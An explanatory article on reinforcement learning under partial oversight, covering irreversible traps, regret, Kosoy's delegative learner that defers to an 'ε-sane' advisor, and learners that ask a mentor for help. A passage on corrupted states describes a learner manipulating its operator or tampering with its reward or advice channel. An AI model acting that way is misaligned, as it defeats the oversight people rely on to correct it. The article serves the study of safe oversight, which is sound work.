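# Learning from an advisor who can prevent catastrophes without full supervision

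## Learners, overseers and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and favoring those that earn reward. It suits games and simulators, where a bad move does no lasting damage, but not tasks in which some errors are permanent, because the program finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. One remedy is an overseer, a person or another program that can stop or replace the learner's action. Making every decision for the learner would take as much work as doing the task by hand, so research on partial oversight studies learners that act mostly on their own, with an overseer that steps in only to prevent a catastrophe. A catastrophe is harm so bad or so permanent that it must not happen even once, including during learning. The main questions are how competent the overseer must be and how often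 it must act. A harder question is whether the arrangement still works when the learner is more capable than the overseer.

### Rewards, policies and regret

The learner, also called the agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the learner picks an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions the streets it can take, and the reward 100 points per parcel. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness, this setup is a Markov decision process, or MDP. This condition is less restrictive than it sounds because the state can always include more of the past.

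A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the learner is looking for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Over an endless run that total could be infinite, so theorists multiply a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the interaction then lasts about 100 steps on average, and with γ = 0 only the next reward counts. A permanent loss of one point per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. A learner with a low γ therefore has little reason to avoid permanent losses, so theorists who study such losses let γ approach 1 or fix a long horizon of T steps.

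Regret is how much worse the learner does than a reference policy while it is still learning. The reference is usually the best possible policy, though some authors use the overseer's. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, and this is the standard formal meaning of "the agent has learned its environment". For example, if total regret grows like the square root of T, the learner has lost 100 points after 10,000 steps and 1,000 points after a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and keeps falling. If regret is linear, the learner loses a fixed amount per step forever.

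### A trap and its twin

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example in which a learner cannot achieve sublinear regret. The learner has two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it earns 1 per step. If it ever takes b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does there. The second state is a trap because the long-run value lost on entering it cannot be recovered. Another world has the same two states, but there b earns 1 per step and a leads to the trap. The learner does not know which world it is in. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

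No algorithm does well in both worlds. Every proposed solution drops one of the premises behind this result.

Before the first action, the learner sees the same starting state and the same two actions in both worlds, and has received no reward. Any algorithm therefore takes action a first with the same probability p in both. It falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the original world and p in the twin. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. The trap is permanent, so a learner that falls in at the first step loses a point on every step of the run. Over T steps, expected regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least about T/2, which is linear in T.

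Greater intelligence does not help here. The learner knows exactly which world it is in after a single action, but in the bad case that action has already put it in the trap. Caution alone does not reduce regret either. Suppose a third action, c, is safe in both worlds and gives half a point each time. A learner that always takes c avoids the trap but never learns which world it is in, and it loses T/2 points compared with the best policy, the same as the coin-tosser. If the trap were a crashed ambulance, most people would much prefer the cautious learner. The two learners have the same regret, which is a reason not to treat regret as a measure of harm.

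### What the usual escapes assume

Most learning theory reaches positive results anyway, and it does so by assuming the difficulty away in one of a few places.

The most common way to rule out irreversible mistakes is to assume that somebody can reset the world to its starting state. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014), for instance, divides the learner's time into episodes of a fixed length τ and adds up the regret from each episode to get the total. If every episode begins from the starting state, a wrong first choice between a and b loses the learner at most τ points, and it chooses correctly from the second episode on. Its total regret therefore never exceeds τ, however long it runs. The assumption holds for a video game, but Kosoy gives a spaceship, surgery and rescue work as examples where it fails.

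Letting the learner make its fatal mistakes in a simulator first may not be enough. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argued in *Trial without Error* (2017) that accurate simulation of humans was infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving humans. The strength of this objection depends on how good the available simulators are. Plaut and colleagues raise an objection that depends less on simulator quality, which is that a sufficiently general agent will, once deployed, meet situations that no laboratory contained.

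Another assumption is that every state remains reachable from every other state under some policy. Researchers often call such environments ergodic or communicating, though definitions vary (a stricter one requires that *every* fixed policy eventually settle into a single, connected set of states). Under this assumption no mistake is final, so an algorithm can favor whatever it has tried least. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. A helicopter, for example, cannot return to its starting point after a crash. They proposed restricting the learner to policies that preserve a way back with a chosen probability. Finding the best such policy exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they used an efficient method that keeps the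 safety guarantee but gives up some exploration. The learner still needs enough information about the environment to determine whether a way back exists, which it doesn't have in the two-action example.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an algorithm built for reversible worlds can fail completely in a world that is only slightly irreversible, because it disregards the possibility of complete failure. They contrast this with the assumption, common in statistics, that noise follows a bell curve. When that assumption is slightly wrong, the methods that rely on it usually fail only marginally.

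A less obvious way around the problem of traps is to redefine regret. This definition compares the learner with the best anyone could do from its current position, rather than with a policy that would have avoided the trap. All actions are equally useless inside a trap, so a trapped learner counts as acting optimally and its regret stops growing. Plaut and colleagues put much earlier work in this category, including results on "asymptotic optimality", the property that an agent's value eventually approaches the best value attainable from its current position.

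Cohen and colleagues proved that meeting this forgiving standard is dangerous. An agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer could simulate can never rule out that some neglected course of action yields more reward than anything it has seen, so it must keep trying everything forever. If one of those courses would destroy it with at least some fixed probability each time, one of the attempts eventually will. Their theorem is more general: for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. Applied to the agent's destruction, this means that the agent is either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated, unable even to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring.

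The theorem concerns the limit and does not bound when this happens, so an agent of this kind might run for a very long time first. It also does not apply to agents with a more modest guarantee. But it does identify the source of the problem as the requirement that the agent eventually be optimal in every environment, which better engineering of the exploration will not remove. Kosoy similarly remarks that algorithms with sublinear regret in the forgiving sense end up entering every trap they encounter if the class of environments is general enough.

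The remaining option is to give the learner prior knowledge, so that the two worlds no longer look the same to it at the start. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the learner begins with a set of states that it knows to be safe, which can be as small as one state with an action that leads back to it. The learner builds a statistical model of how safe the other states are and how uncertain it is about each. It visits a new state only if the model classifies it as safe and a safe route leads there and back. Among the states that might enlarge the safe set, it goes to the one it is most uncertain about. This works if safety varies smoothly enough for a measurement in one state to be informative about nearby states. The method doesn't help in the two-action example, because nothing about the starting state indicates what b will do, and telling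 the learner that a is safe there would already solve the problem.

García and Fernández (2015) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner in a high-risk environment needs some outside knowledge, because otherwise it has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. They also found that initial knowledge is not enough on its own, because later exploration takes the learner into states that this knowledge did not cover. Kosoy points out that if a person can do a task, that person already has the necessary knowledge. The difficulty is transferring it to the learner, and much of what people know about danger is intuitive and hard to write down as a specification. It may be easier to let the person show what to do when the need arises.

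In the two-action example, the learner needs only one demonstration. It hands its first decision to an overseer who knows the world, and the overseer takes a. From the reward of 1, the learner learns that it is in the original world, so it never has to ask again. The difficulty now lies in the assumption that the overseer will not take b.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Engineers often describe reliability as an average, which is misleading when one failure ends the run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

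Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, show how a sensible-looking objective can hide this. Their delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point for every time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with somebody wrecking the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average reward per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a lifetime total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and goes on earning. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process non-ergodic when the average over many robots making one trip each differs from the average over many trips by one robot.

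Sublinear regret means that average regret per step goes to zero. Whether it also limits the chance of ruin depends on which policy the learner is compared with. Suppose the comparison policy stays out of the trap, and the learner falls in early with probability p. The learner's expected regret is then roughly pT, which grows more slowly than T only if p shrinks toward zero as T grows. Under this definition, sublinear regret requires the total chance of ruin to vanish. Some definitions instead compare the learner with the best policy from its current state, even if that state is the trap, and then sublinear regret doesn't require this.

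Plaut and colleagues build the stricter requirement into their model. They write μₜ for the probability that step t passes without catastrophe, given that none has happened before, so the chance of getting through the whole run is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The learner's total shortfall compared with the overseer, summed over all steps, must approach zero as the planned length of the run increases. Risks add up over the steps of any single run, so a learner set up for a million steps has to be more careful at each step than one set up for a thousand.

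### Catastrophes, and how late an overseer can stop them

Catastrophes overlap with traps, but they are identified by judgment rather than by rewards. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a catastrophe generally as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In this model, a judge looks at transcripts of what the agent observed and did, and marks some of them as catastrophic. The judge should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were of a kind it could fairly be expected to handle. A single catastrophic transcript in the real world means the whole attempt has failed. A learning algorithm is then described by the probability of such a failure and the reward it collects if none occurs.

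The judge in this model can rule on invented transcripts before the agent takes its first real action, but has no time to rule on live ones. The model also makes the strong assumption that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. If the judge looked only at outcomes, no policy would meet this condition, because some conceivable environment would bring about the bad outcome regardless of what the agent did. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decisions and understand which were bad.

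Saunders and colleagues also leave the definition to the overseer, treating an action as catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive is allowed to go too slowly but not to hit anyone.

A catastrophe need not be a trap in the formal sense. A delivery robot that kills a pedestrian may earn just as much afterward. If its reward does not reflect the harm, the state after the accident is not a trap, and a guarantee of low regret does not cover it. Either someone has to include the harm in the reward, or the overseer has to convey it by refusing actions. Conversely, a business agent that signs a bad permanent contract may have entered a trap without causing a catastrophe.

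What an overseer has to know also depends on how late a catastrophe can still be prevented. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if changing course just before it happens would avert it. They worked with old Atari games, in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In the tennis-like game Pong, one such outcome was the paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen, which can be prevented by moving the paddle up at the last moment. Losing a point, however, is often unavoidable by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, because the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. They call catastrophes like this non-local, and driving has both kinds.

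An overseer who guards against locally avoidable catastrophes needs to recognize imminent danger and know one action that averts it, but doesn't need to be skilled at the task. To guard against a non-local catastrophe, the overseer must recognize the decisive error when it happens, while everything still looks fine. This takes about as much understanding of the environment as doing the task well. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, so their results cover only the case that demands less of the overseer.

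The theory of traps makes no such distinction. The learner enters a trap when the long-run value becomes unrecoverable, which may be long before anything visibly goes wrong. An overseer who "never enters a trap" must therefore recognize non-local errors too, so a theorem that assumes such an overseer assumes more than the ability to step in when danger is visible.

### Who has to notice the danger

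In 1959, John McCarthy proposed a program that could take advice from outside. Later reinforcement learning methods for using advice differ mainly in who decides when it is needed, and whoever decides must be able to recognize danger in advance.

In the "ask for help" approach, the learner decides when to hand a single decision to the overseer, who acts in its place. The learner then updates its policy as though it had chosen the action itself. The standard reference is Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral dissertation that later authors usually cite as 1997. As García and Fernández describe it, Clouse tried two rules for when to ask. One spread the requests evenly over the learning period. The other had the learner ask when its estimates of the available actions' values were close together, on the assumption that it was then unsure which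 to take. The second rule works poorly in mazes, where the true values of neighboring moves are nearly equal, so the learner keeps asking about choices that hardly matter. Failing to ask is worse for safety, and this happens when a learner is confidently wrong about a fatal action, because its estimates are then well separated. Delegation saves the overseer's attention, but how well it works depends on how well the learner recognizes what it doesn't know.

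The overseer can instead watch the learner and step in without being asked. Clouse and Paul Utgoff built a simple version in 1992, in which a human teacher monitored the learner and supplied an action whenever the teacher thought it necessary. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the human sees every proposed action before it reaches the environment, replaces any catastrophic one with a safe one and penalizes the learner. The learner doesn't need to be aware of the danger, but the overseer has to notice every danger in time, which rules out tasks that run faster than a person can react. García and Fernández add that constant monitoring may be impractical, and that these methods offer no rule for the best moment to intervene, so teachers rely on intuition. To reduce the human's work, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on the human's blocking decisions to take over the monitoring.

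The remaining arrangement replaces live judgment with an automatic filter, which checks each proposed action against a rule fixed in advance and lets through only those that pass. In work by Alborz Geramifard and colleagues from 2011 to 2013, a function uses a list of forbidden states to test whether an action is safe. If the action fails, the program carries out a teacher's action instead. Such a filter avoids human fatigue, and only computation limits its speed. But its designer has to notice the danger and describe it correctly before the learner starts. García and Fernández name as weak points the need to model the forbidden states correctly and the assumption that at least a partial model of the system is available. In later work, filters called "shields" are computed from formal safety rules.

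These arrangements overlap. García and Fernández describe a method for continuous controls, such as steering, that takes a weighted average of the learner's action and the teacher's. This amounts to asking for help if the learner lowers its own weight when unsure, and to intervention if the teacher lowers that weight after losing confidence in the learner.

Mathematical guarantees for this kind of learning came late. Much of the early work on advice aimed to speed up learning, and García and Fernández note that some of the methods in their survey were not designed with safety in mind. Christiano's 2016 definition and the 2017 Atari experiments made avoiding even one catastrophe the explicit goal, but did not prove that a learner could meet it and still learn the task. Kosoy wrote in 2019 that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet proved a regret bound for a learner that avoids traps by using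 prior knowledge or human help. She proved one for environments with finitely many states. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended such guarantees to infinitely many states, for learners that can tell when a situation is unlike anything they have asked about before.

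## Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's 2019 proof uses the ask-for-help approach, without resets. At any step, the learner can delegate its decision to an overseer, and it then sees the overseer's action and the resulting state. Kosoy calls the overseer the advisor and the setting delegative reinforcement learning.

### The advisor and the list of hypotheses

The advisor can be mediocre at the task but must never make a permanent mistake. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane, where ε is a number between 0 and 1, if two conditions hold in every state:

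1. The advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value.
2. The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε.

The value of an action here is the maximum total discounted reward that the learner can still collect after taking it, multiplied by 1 − γ to scale it to between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the effect of temporary losses on this value shrinks to zero, while permanent losses still lower it. For a delivery robot, a detour of ten streets is as good in the limit as the direct route, so a sane advisor may take it. The advisor may not drive into a canal, because that has a lower value even in the limit. The second condition uses values at γ just below 1, where the detour is still slightly worse than the direct route, so the advisor must also take the direct route some of the time.

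How hard it is for an advisor to be sane depends on the environment. With four slot machines, no pull does permanent damage, and an advisor who picks machines at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/4. But if all future reward depends on a single game of chess against a perfect opponent, any move that turns a drawn position into a lost one is a trap. A sane advisor must never make such a move, and no grandmaster can guarantee that.

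The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses and gives each the same probability. Each hypothesis pairs a model of the world, which gives the probability of every next state after every action, with a model of the advisor, which gives the probability of every action in every state. The learner already knows which states give a reward, and under each hypothesis the advisor is ε-sane for that hypothesis's world. Because of this pairing, the learner can draw conclusions about the world from what the advisor does.

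### How the learner decides when to ask

The learner divides time into intervals of T steps and works as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis.
3. It checks the action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, with any probability above zero, the learner takes it. If there is even one under which the advisor would never take it, the learner delegates.
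4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Sometimes the learner drops the hypothesis it was following. For the rest of that interval, it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the advisor if none does.

Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it is an established method called posterior sampling. Kosoy adds the check, which is a test of support (the set of actions a policy might take). If the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes is one the real advisor might take, and a sane advisor takes no action that leads into a trap. So the learner can avoid traps without knowing where they are or why they are dangerous, as long as it can predict what the advisor would never do.

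In the two-world example, a sane advisor always takes a in the original world and always takes b in its twin. Suppose the learner draws the twin, where b is best. The advisor would never take b in the original world, so b fails the test and the learner delegates. If the learner had drawn the original world, a would have failed because the advisor would never take it in the twin. The advisor takes a, which has probability zero in the twin, so the learner removes the twin from its list, and a passes the test every time from then on. The learner has no regret, since the delegated step earned its point like any other.

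Dropping improbable hypotheses allows the learner to take calculated risks. Otherwise, a single million-to-one hypothesis would be enough to make it ask the advisor before crossing a bridge. However, the learner might drop the true hypothesis. This can happen on at most N − 1 occasions, each with probability at most η, so the total probability is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses. If the advisor is sane and the list contains the true hypothesis, the learner can enter an avoidable trap only after dropping that hypothesis.

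The number of delegations is also limited, because the learner learns something from each one. It typically delegates when there is an action that the advisor would take with probability above ε under one hypothesis and never under another. Watching the advisor helps to tell the two hypotheses apart, and both have a probability of at least η, since the learner drops any hypothesis below that threshold. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the learner's uncertainty, on average, by an amount at least proportional to ηε. This uncertainty starts at ln N and cannot fall below zero, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N / (ηε).

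### The bound, with numbers in it

Kosoy's theorem bounds the learner's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times the sum of four terms. Writing A for the number of actions, the sum is

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)·T·ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)·T·ln N / η²)·(1/ε + A).

The first term covers the runs in which the learner discards the true hypothesis. The second is the reward lost by changing plans between intervals. It contains t̄, which is roughly the number of steps' worth of full reward that a recoverable mistake loses. The third term is the reward lost by following wrong hypotheses, and the fourth comes from the steps on which the learner delegates when it could have followed the best policy.

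The designer chooses η and T. A small η makes it unlikely that the learner drops the truth, but it also means more delegations. Long intervals mean fewer changes of plan but more time spent on a wrong hypothesis. The four terms shrink at the same rate if η falls as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). In every one of the N worlds, regret is then at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

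where C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. Regret here is on the scale from 0 to 1, so 0.1 means losing a tenth of the full reward. The number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes sixteen times as long, the bound on the average loss per step halves and the bound on delegations only doubles. That is a very good trade for the advisor, who has to attend to a smaller and smaller share of the decisions.

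The bound is less encouraging with actual numbers. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, an advisor who finds the best action more than one time in ten, and a t̄ of 9 (so a recoverable mistake loses about nine steps), the product in square brackets is about 3.2 × 10⁸. Ignoring C, bringing the bound down to 0.1 requires 1 − γ to be about 3 × 10^(−13). That is a horizon of about 3 trillion steps, or about 100,000 years at one step per second. Over this horizon, again ignoring C, the companion bound gives at most a 20% chance of more than 5.7 million delegations, which is about two per million steps.

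Most of this comes from the N⁶ factor. With 20 hypotheses instead of 10, the required horizon grows 83-fold. With an ε of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it grows only sevenfold, so a mediocre advisor lengthens the horizon much less than an uncertain learner does. Ten hypotheses is also very few, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the world produce about a million.

These figures are upper limits, and the algorithm can do far better. In the two-world example, the formula guarantees a regret of 0.1 only once the horizon reaches about 1.3 million steps, although the learner's actual regret is zero from the start. Kosoy expected that other kinds of bound were possible, such as ones based on the number of states and actions, and left them for later. The theorem shows that a learner can avoid traps and still approach optimal performance with little help, but it is not much use for predicting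 how long a particular learner would take.

### Why the learner can do better than its advisor

A learner that always delegated would be as safe as its advisor and no better at the task. Suppose one of the four slot machines pays a point every time and the others pay nothing. An advisor who picks at random averages a quarter of a point per pull and never improves. The learner can see that the advisor might pull any of them, so every machine passes the support test, and the learner can find the paying machine by itself and stay there. It relies on the advisor only to learn which actions are safe, and uses the rewards to learn which of those are good.

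The gap between the learner and the advisor widens when a task needs many good decisions in a row. If the best route requires picking the right one of four safe options 20 times in a row, an advisor who picks among them at random completes it about once in a trillion attempts, while a learner that has learned how its environment works can complete it every time.

The learner can combine the advisor's possible actions more skillfully than the advisor does, but it cannot add to them. The advisor must therefore have some chance of taking the best action in every state. If a surgeon would never use an unfamiliar technique, the technique fails the support test under the true hypothesis, and the learner is not allowed to use it even if it is safe and much better.

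### Where the premises give way

The first premise is that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct, including about exactly how the advisor behaves. The learner delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so an error they all share won't prompt it to delegate. Suppose a delivery robot has ten candidate maps, all drawn before a bridge collapsed. Under every map, the advisor might cross the bridge, so the robot crosses without asking, even though the real advisor knows about the collapse and would have stopped it.

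If something happens that has probability zero under every remaining hypothesis, the contradiction is visible because the algorithm's update divides by zero. Kosoy lets the learner behave arbitrarily after that, for instance by going back to equal probabilities, since this never happens while the true hypothesis is on the list. A designer who doubted the list would probably prefer the learner to hand over control.

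The premise that the advisor never slips is just as fragile, because the support test checks only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is above zero. Suppose that in any state the advisor takes each wrong action once in a billion times. If the learner's hypotheses include these slips, no action has probability zero, so every action passes the test and the learner never delegates. In the two-world example, the learner would act on its first draw and fall into the trap half the time, whereas the advisor would have fallen in once in a billion times.

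Leaving the advisor's slips out of the hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose the advisor accidentally runs a red light once and nothing happens. Every hypothesis under which the advisor always stops at red lights then has probability zero, so the learner may be free to run red lights from then on.

Michael Cohen, who worked on the curiosity theorem described earlier, raised this problem in an online discussion with Kosoy in 2021. He asked whether anything limits the learner's probability of falling into a trap if the advisor's probability is 10^(−9). Kosoy agreed that nothing in the paper does. She said the result would be straightforward to extend to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with a probability δ far smaller than ε, but she had worked out the details only for δ = 0.

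The extension presumably needs a test with a threshold between δ and ε, so that "might take" means "takes more often than by accident". Delegating would then carry its own risk, because the advisor could slip. With a δ of one in a billion and the 5.7 million delegations of the numerical example, the chance of at least one slip would be about 0.6%.

Cohen instead wanted a limit on how much more likely the learner is than the advisor to take an unsafe action, without the designer having to know the advisor's error rates beforehand. Kosoy answered that her best bound does require knowing δ and ε. A designer who doesn't know them can tie the assumed values to the horizon so that they eventually become correct, but then has no numerical bound for any particular horizon. She said her learner needs stronger assumptions because it has to approach the best possible performance, which the advisor doesn't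 reach, while Cohen's only had to imitate the advisor well. That seems right, so the choice between the two approaches depends on how much performance the designer is willing to give up.

The number of states does not appear in the bound, but finiteness matters for defining traps. Kosoy defines them by the limit of an action's value as γ approaches 1, which always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Without that limit, "loses long-run value" may have no clear meaning, so extending the guarantees to infinitely many states takes a different approach to what the advisor knows. The designer must also fix the horizon in advance because η and T depend on it, so a learner tuned for a million steps has no guarantee for a billion.

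### Earlier versions with other advisors

Kosoy arrived at the sane advisor by weakening the much stronger assumptions about the advisor in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). There, only the advisor sees the reward, so the learner must infer both what is safe and what is desirable from the advisor's choices. The advisor is a "soft maximizer", meaning that its probability of taking an action falls exponentially, at a rate β, with the value that action loses. The proof requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the horizon in steps.

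In an example from the discussion of that essay, one action is fatal, one earns nothing and one earns a point. With a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000. At that value of β, the advisor takes the fatal action with a probability of around e^(−10,000), which is effectively never. But it prefers the good action to the useless one by only about 1%, because a single wasted step loses a millionth of the total value. Acting alone, the advisor earns about half of what is possible. The learner delegates for a while, notes which action the advisor takes most often, and takes that action from then on, so it earns nearly the maximum.

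That learner delegates when every action it could take has an expected loss above 1/(β·t^(1/3)). This threshold balances the losses from acting alone and from delegating. If the learner acts on its own for most of the t steps, it loses at most about t^(2/3)/β in total from those steps. It also delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time because the advisor is imperfect, so delegating also loses about t^(2/3)/β in total. Both totals approach zero if β grows faster than t^(2/3). According to Kosoy, the proof is easy to adjust if each delegation also carries a fixed penalty.

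A soft maximizer takes every action with some positive probability, so a reader asked how the learner could avoid linear regret. Kosoy answered that both policies vary. As the horizon grows, the advisor becomes more careful and the chance of entering a trap goes to zero. This is mathematically sound, but it is a strange requirement for a human operator, who does not become exponentially more reliable because the machine will run for longer.

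The same essay relaxes the assumption that the advisor knows the true world. If the advisor only has beliefs about it, and the learner correctly takes those beliefs to be well calibrated, the learner approaches the best performance possible given them. The learner can still fall into a trap that the advisor has no reason to suspect.

In October 2017, the essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* replaced the soft maximizer with the two conditions of ε-sanity, but it assumes that the learner sees the reward itself and that the world has finitely many states. Total regret over n steps rose from order n^(2/3) to order n^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 points instead of 10,000 over a million steps, a small increase given that the advisor need only have some chance of acting well. The essay also allows a countably infinite set of hypotheses, but without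 a rate of learning.

Both essays deal with corrupted states, in which the advisor or the reward signal is no longer reliable, for example because the learner has manipulated the operator or tampered with the channel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, described the result in its announcement *New paper* (2019) as a guarantee that the learner never tampers with its reward or its advice, and said that the protection from traps extends to harmful self-modification. The guarantee depends on the advisor never taking an action that could lead to a corrupted state, so corruption is treated as another trap that the advisor already knows how to avoid.

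### When the danger is already there

If a catastrophe is already on its way, a sane advisor must prevent it as quickly as possible. Suppose a bomb has a small chance of going off at every step until somebody disarms it. Any delay then loses long-run value, so the advisor may take only actions on the quickest way to disarm it. An advisor who can do that hardly needs a learner. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges that this requirement is unrealistic for humans.

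Kosoy's November 2017 variant sorts states into three groups. In dangerous states a catastrophe is pending, in safe states somebody has averted it, and in corrupted states the advisor and the reward no longer count. The advisor must still be fully sane in safe states. In dangerous states it may lose a little long-run value at each step, at a rate δ that is essentially the rate at which the catastrophe strikes, but it must avoid larger losses and have some chance of taking the action that best averts the danger.

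Suppose catastrophes happen on a much shorter timescale than the horizon, and the best policy takes τ steps on average to reach safety. Then the learner's regret is of order δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4). This is useful only when δ is small enough to offset (1 − γ)^(−3/4), which grows with the horizon.

Kosoy's example is a code of n binary digits that averts the catastrophe. The advisor types and deletes digits at random. When a code is complete, the advisor almost always deletes it if it is wrong, and confirms it with probability ε if it is right. The advisor can therefore recognize the right code but can find it only by random search, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps. The probability of catastrophe is about 1/n⁵ per step. For n = 40, that is about one in 100 million, while the search takes about a trillion steps, so an advisor working alone is almost certain to fail. The learner has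 a short list of candidate codes, so it can type one in, delegate the decision to confirm it, and see what happens.

The learner's chance of catastrophe shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the advisor's approaches 1. MIRI correctly described this as a case of a learner averting catastrophes that its advisor could not avert alone, but the learner succeeds because it starts with a short list that the advisor lacks. The guarantee also improves very slowly, since the bound is of order n^(−1/4). With the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.4 for a 40-digit code and reaches 1% only at 100 million digits.

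Kosoy interprets the example as a model of approval, in which the typed code is a plan that the advisor accepts or rejects. The advisor must then be able to judge a finished plan, which is easier than devising one but still demanding when the planner is more capable than the advisor.

### Work since 2019

Later work relaxed other premises. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (April 2019) gives a regret bound for a learner that never perceives its reward directly and must estimate it through experiments, which may reduce that reward. Kosoy also proposed a "timeline-driven" form of delegation. In 2021, a commenter on the essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* objected that this form still relies on people behaving well in particular ways, such as giving well-calibrated estimates of their chances of success.

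The support test closely resembles a rule that Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) propose in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. They would replace the principle in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which also depends on what a trusted policy might do.

Research has focused most on the premise that the truth is on the list. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a hypothesis gives a set of possible probabilities for each outcome instead of one exact probability, and the learner prepares for the worst of them, as if an opponent were choosing. Such a hypothesis can be true without describing the world in full. However, a bandit problem is a repeated choice like the slot machines, so it contains no traps for an advisor to prevent. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the idea to worlds with changing states, where a hypothesis may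 predict the result of only one recommended action in each state.

Two papers continue this line of work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines when such learners are feasible to compute. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), agents built on these sets of probabilities did better in the worst case than conventional agents. A robot with ten outdated maps might benefit from hypotheses that leave the state of the bridge unspecified, but it would still need a rule for when to ask its advisor.

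## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of possible worlds and delegates when the worlds on the list disagree. Someone has to write that list, and a robot on a real street never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead describes a learner that asks for help whenever its situation is too far from any in which the overseer, called the mentor, has already shown what to do. The paper proves that this works under certain assumptions. The hardest to meet is that the learner can tell when a situation is unfamiliar, and later experiments suggest that current learners are bad at this.

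### Survival as a product

At each step, the learner observes its situation x and either acts or queries the mentor, who then acts in its place. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if action y is taken in situation x. As before, the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the learner's, both computed on the situations the learner met. If the mentor would have had a 99% chance and the learner has 96%, regret is 0.03. As the planned run gets longer, both regret and the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor should approach zero.

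The learner never sees a payoff, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend without crashing doesn't learn whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. All of the learner's information therefore comes from the mentor's answers. Because payoffs cannot influence the learner's behavior, the same behavior meets the guarantee for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions.

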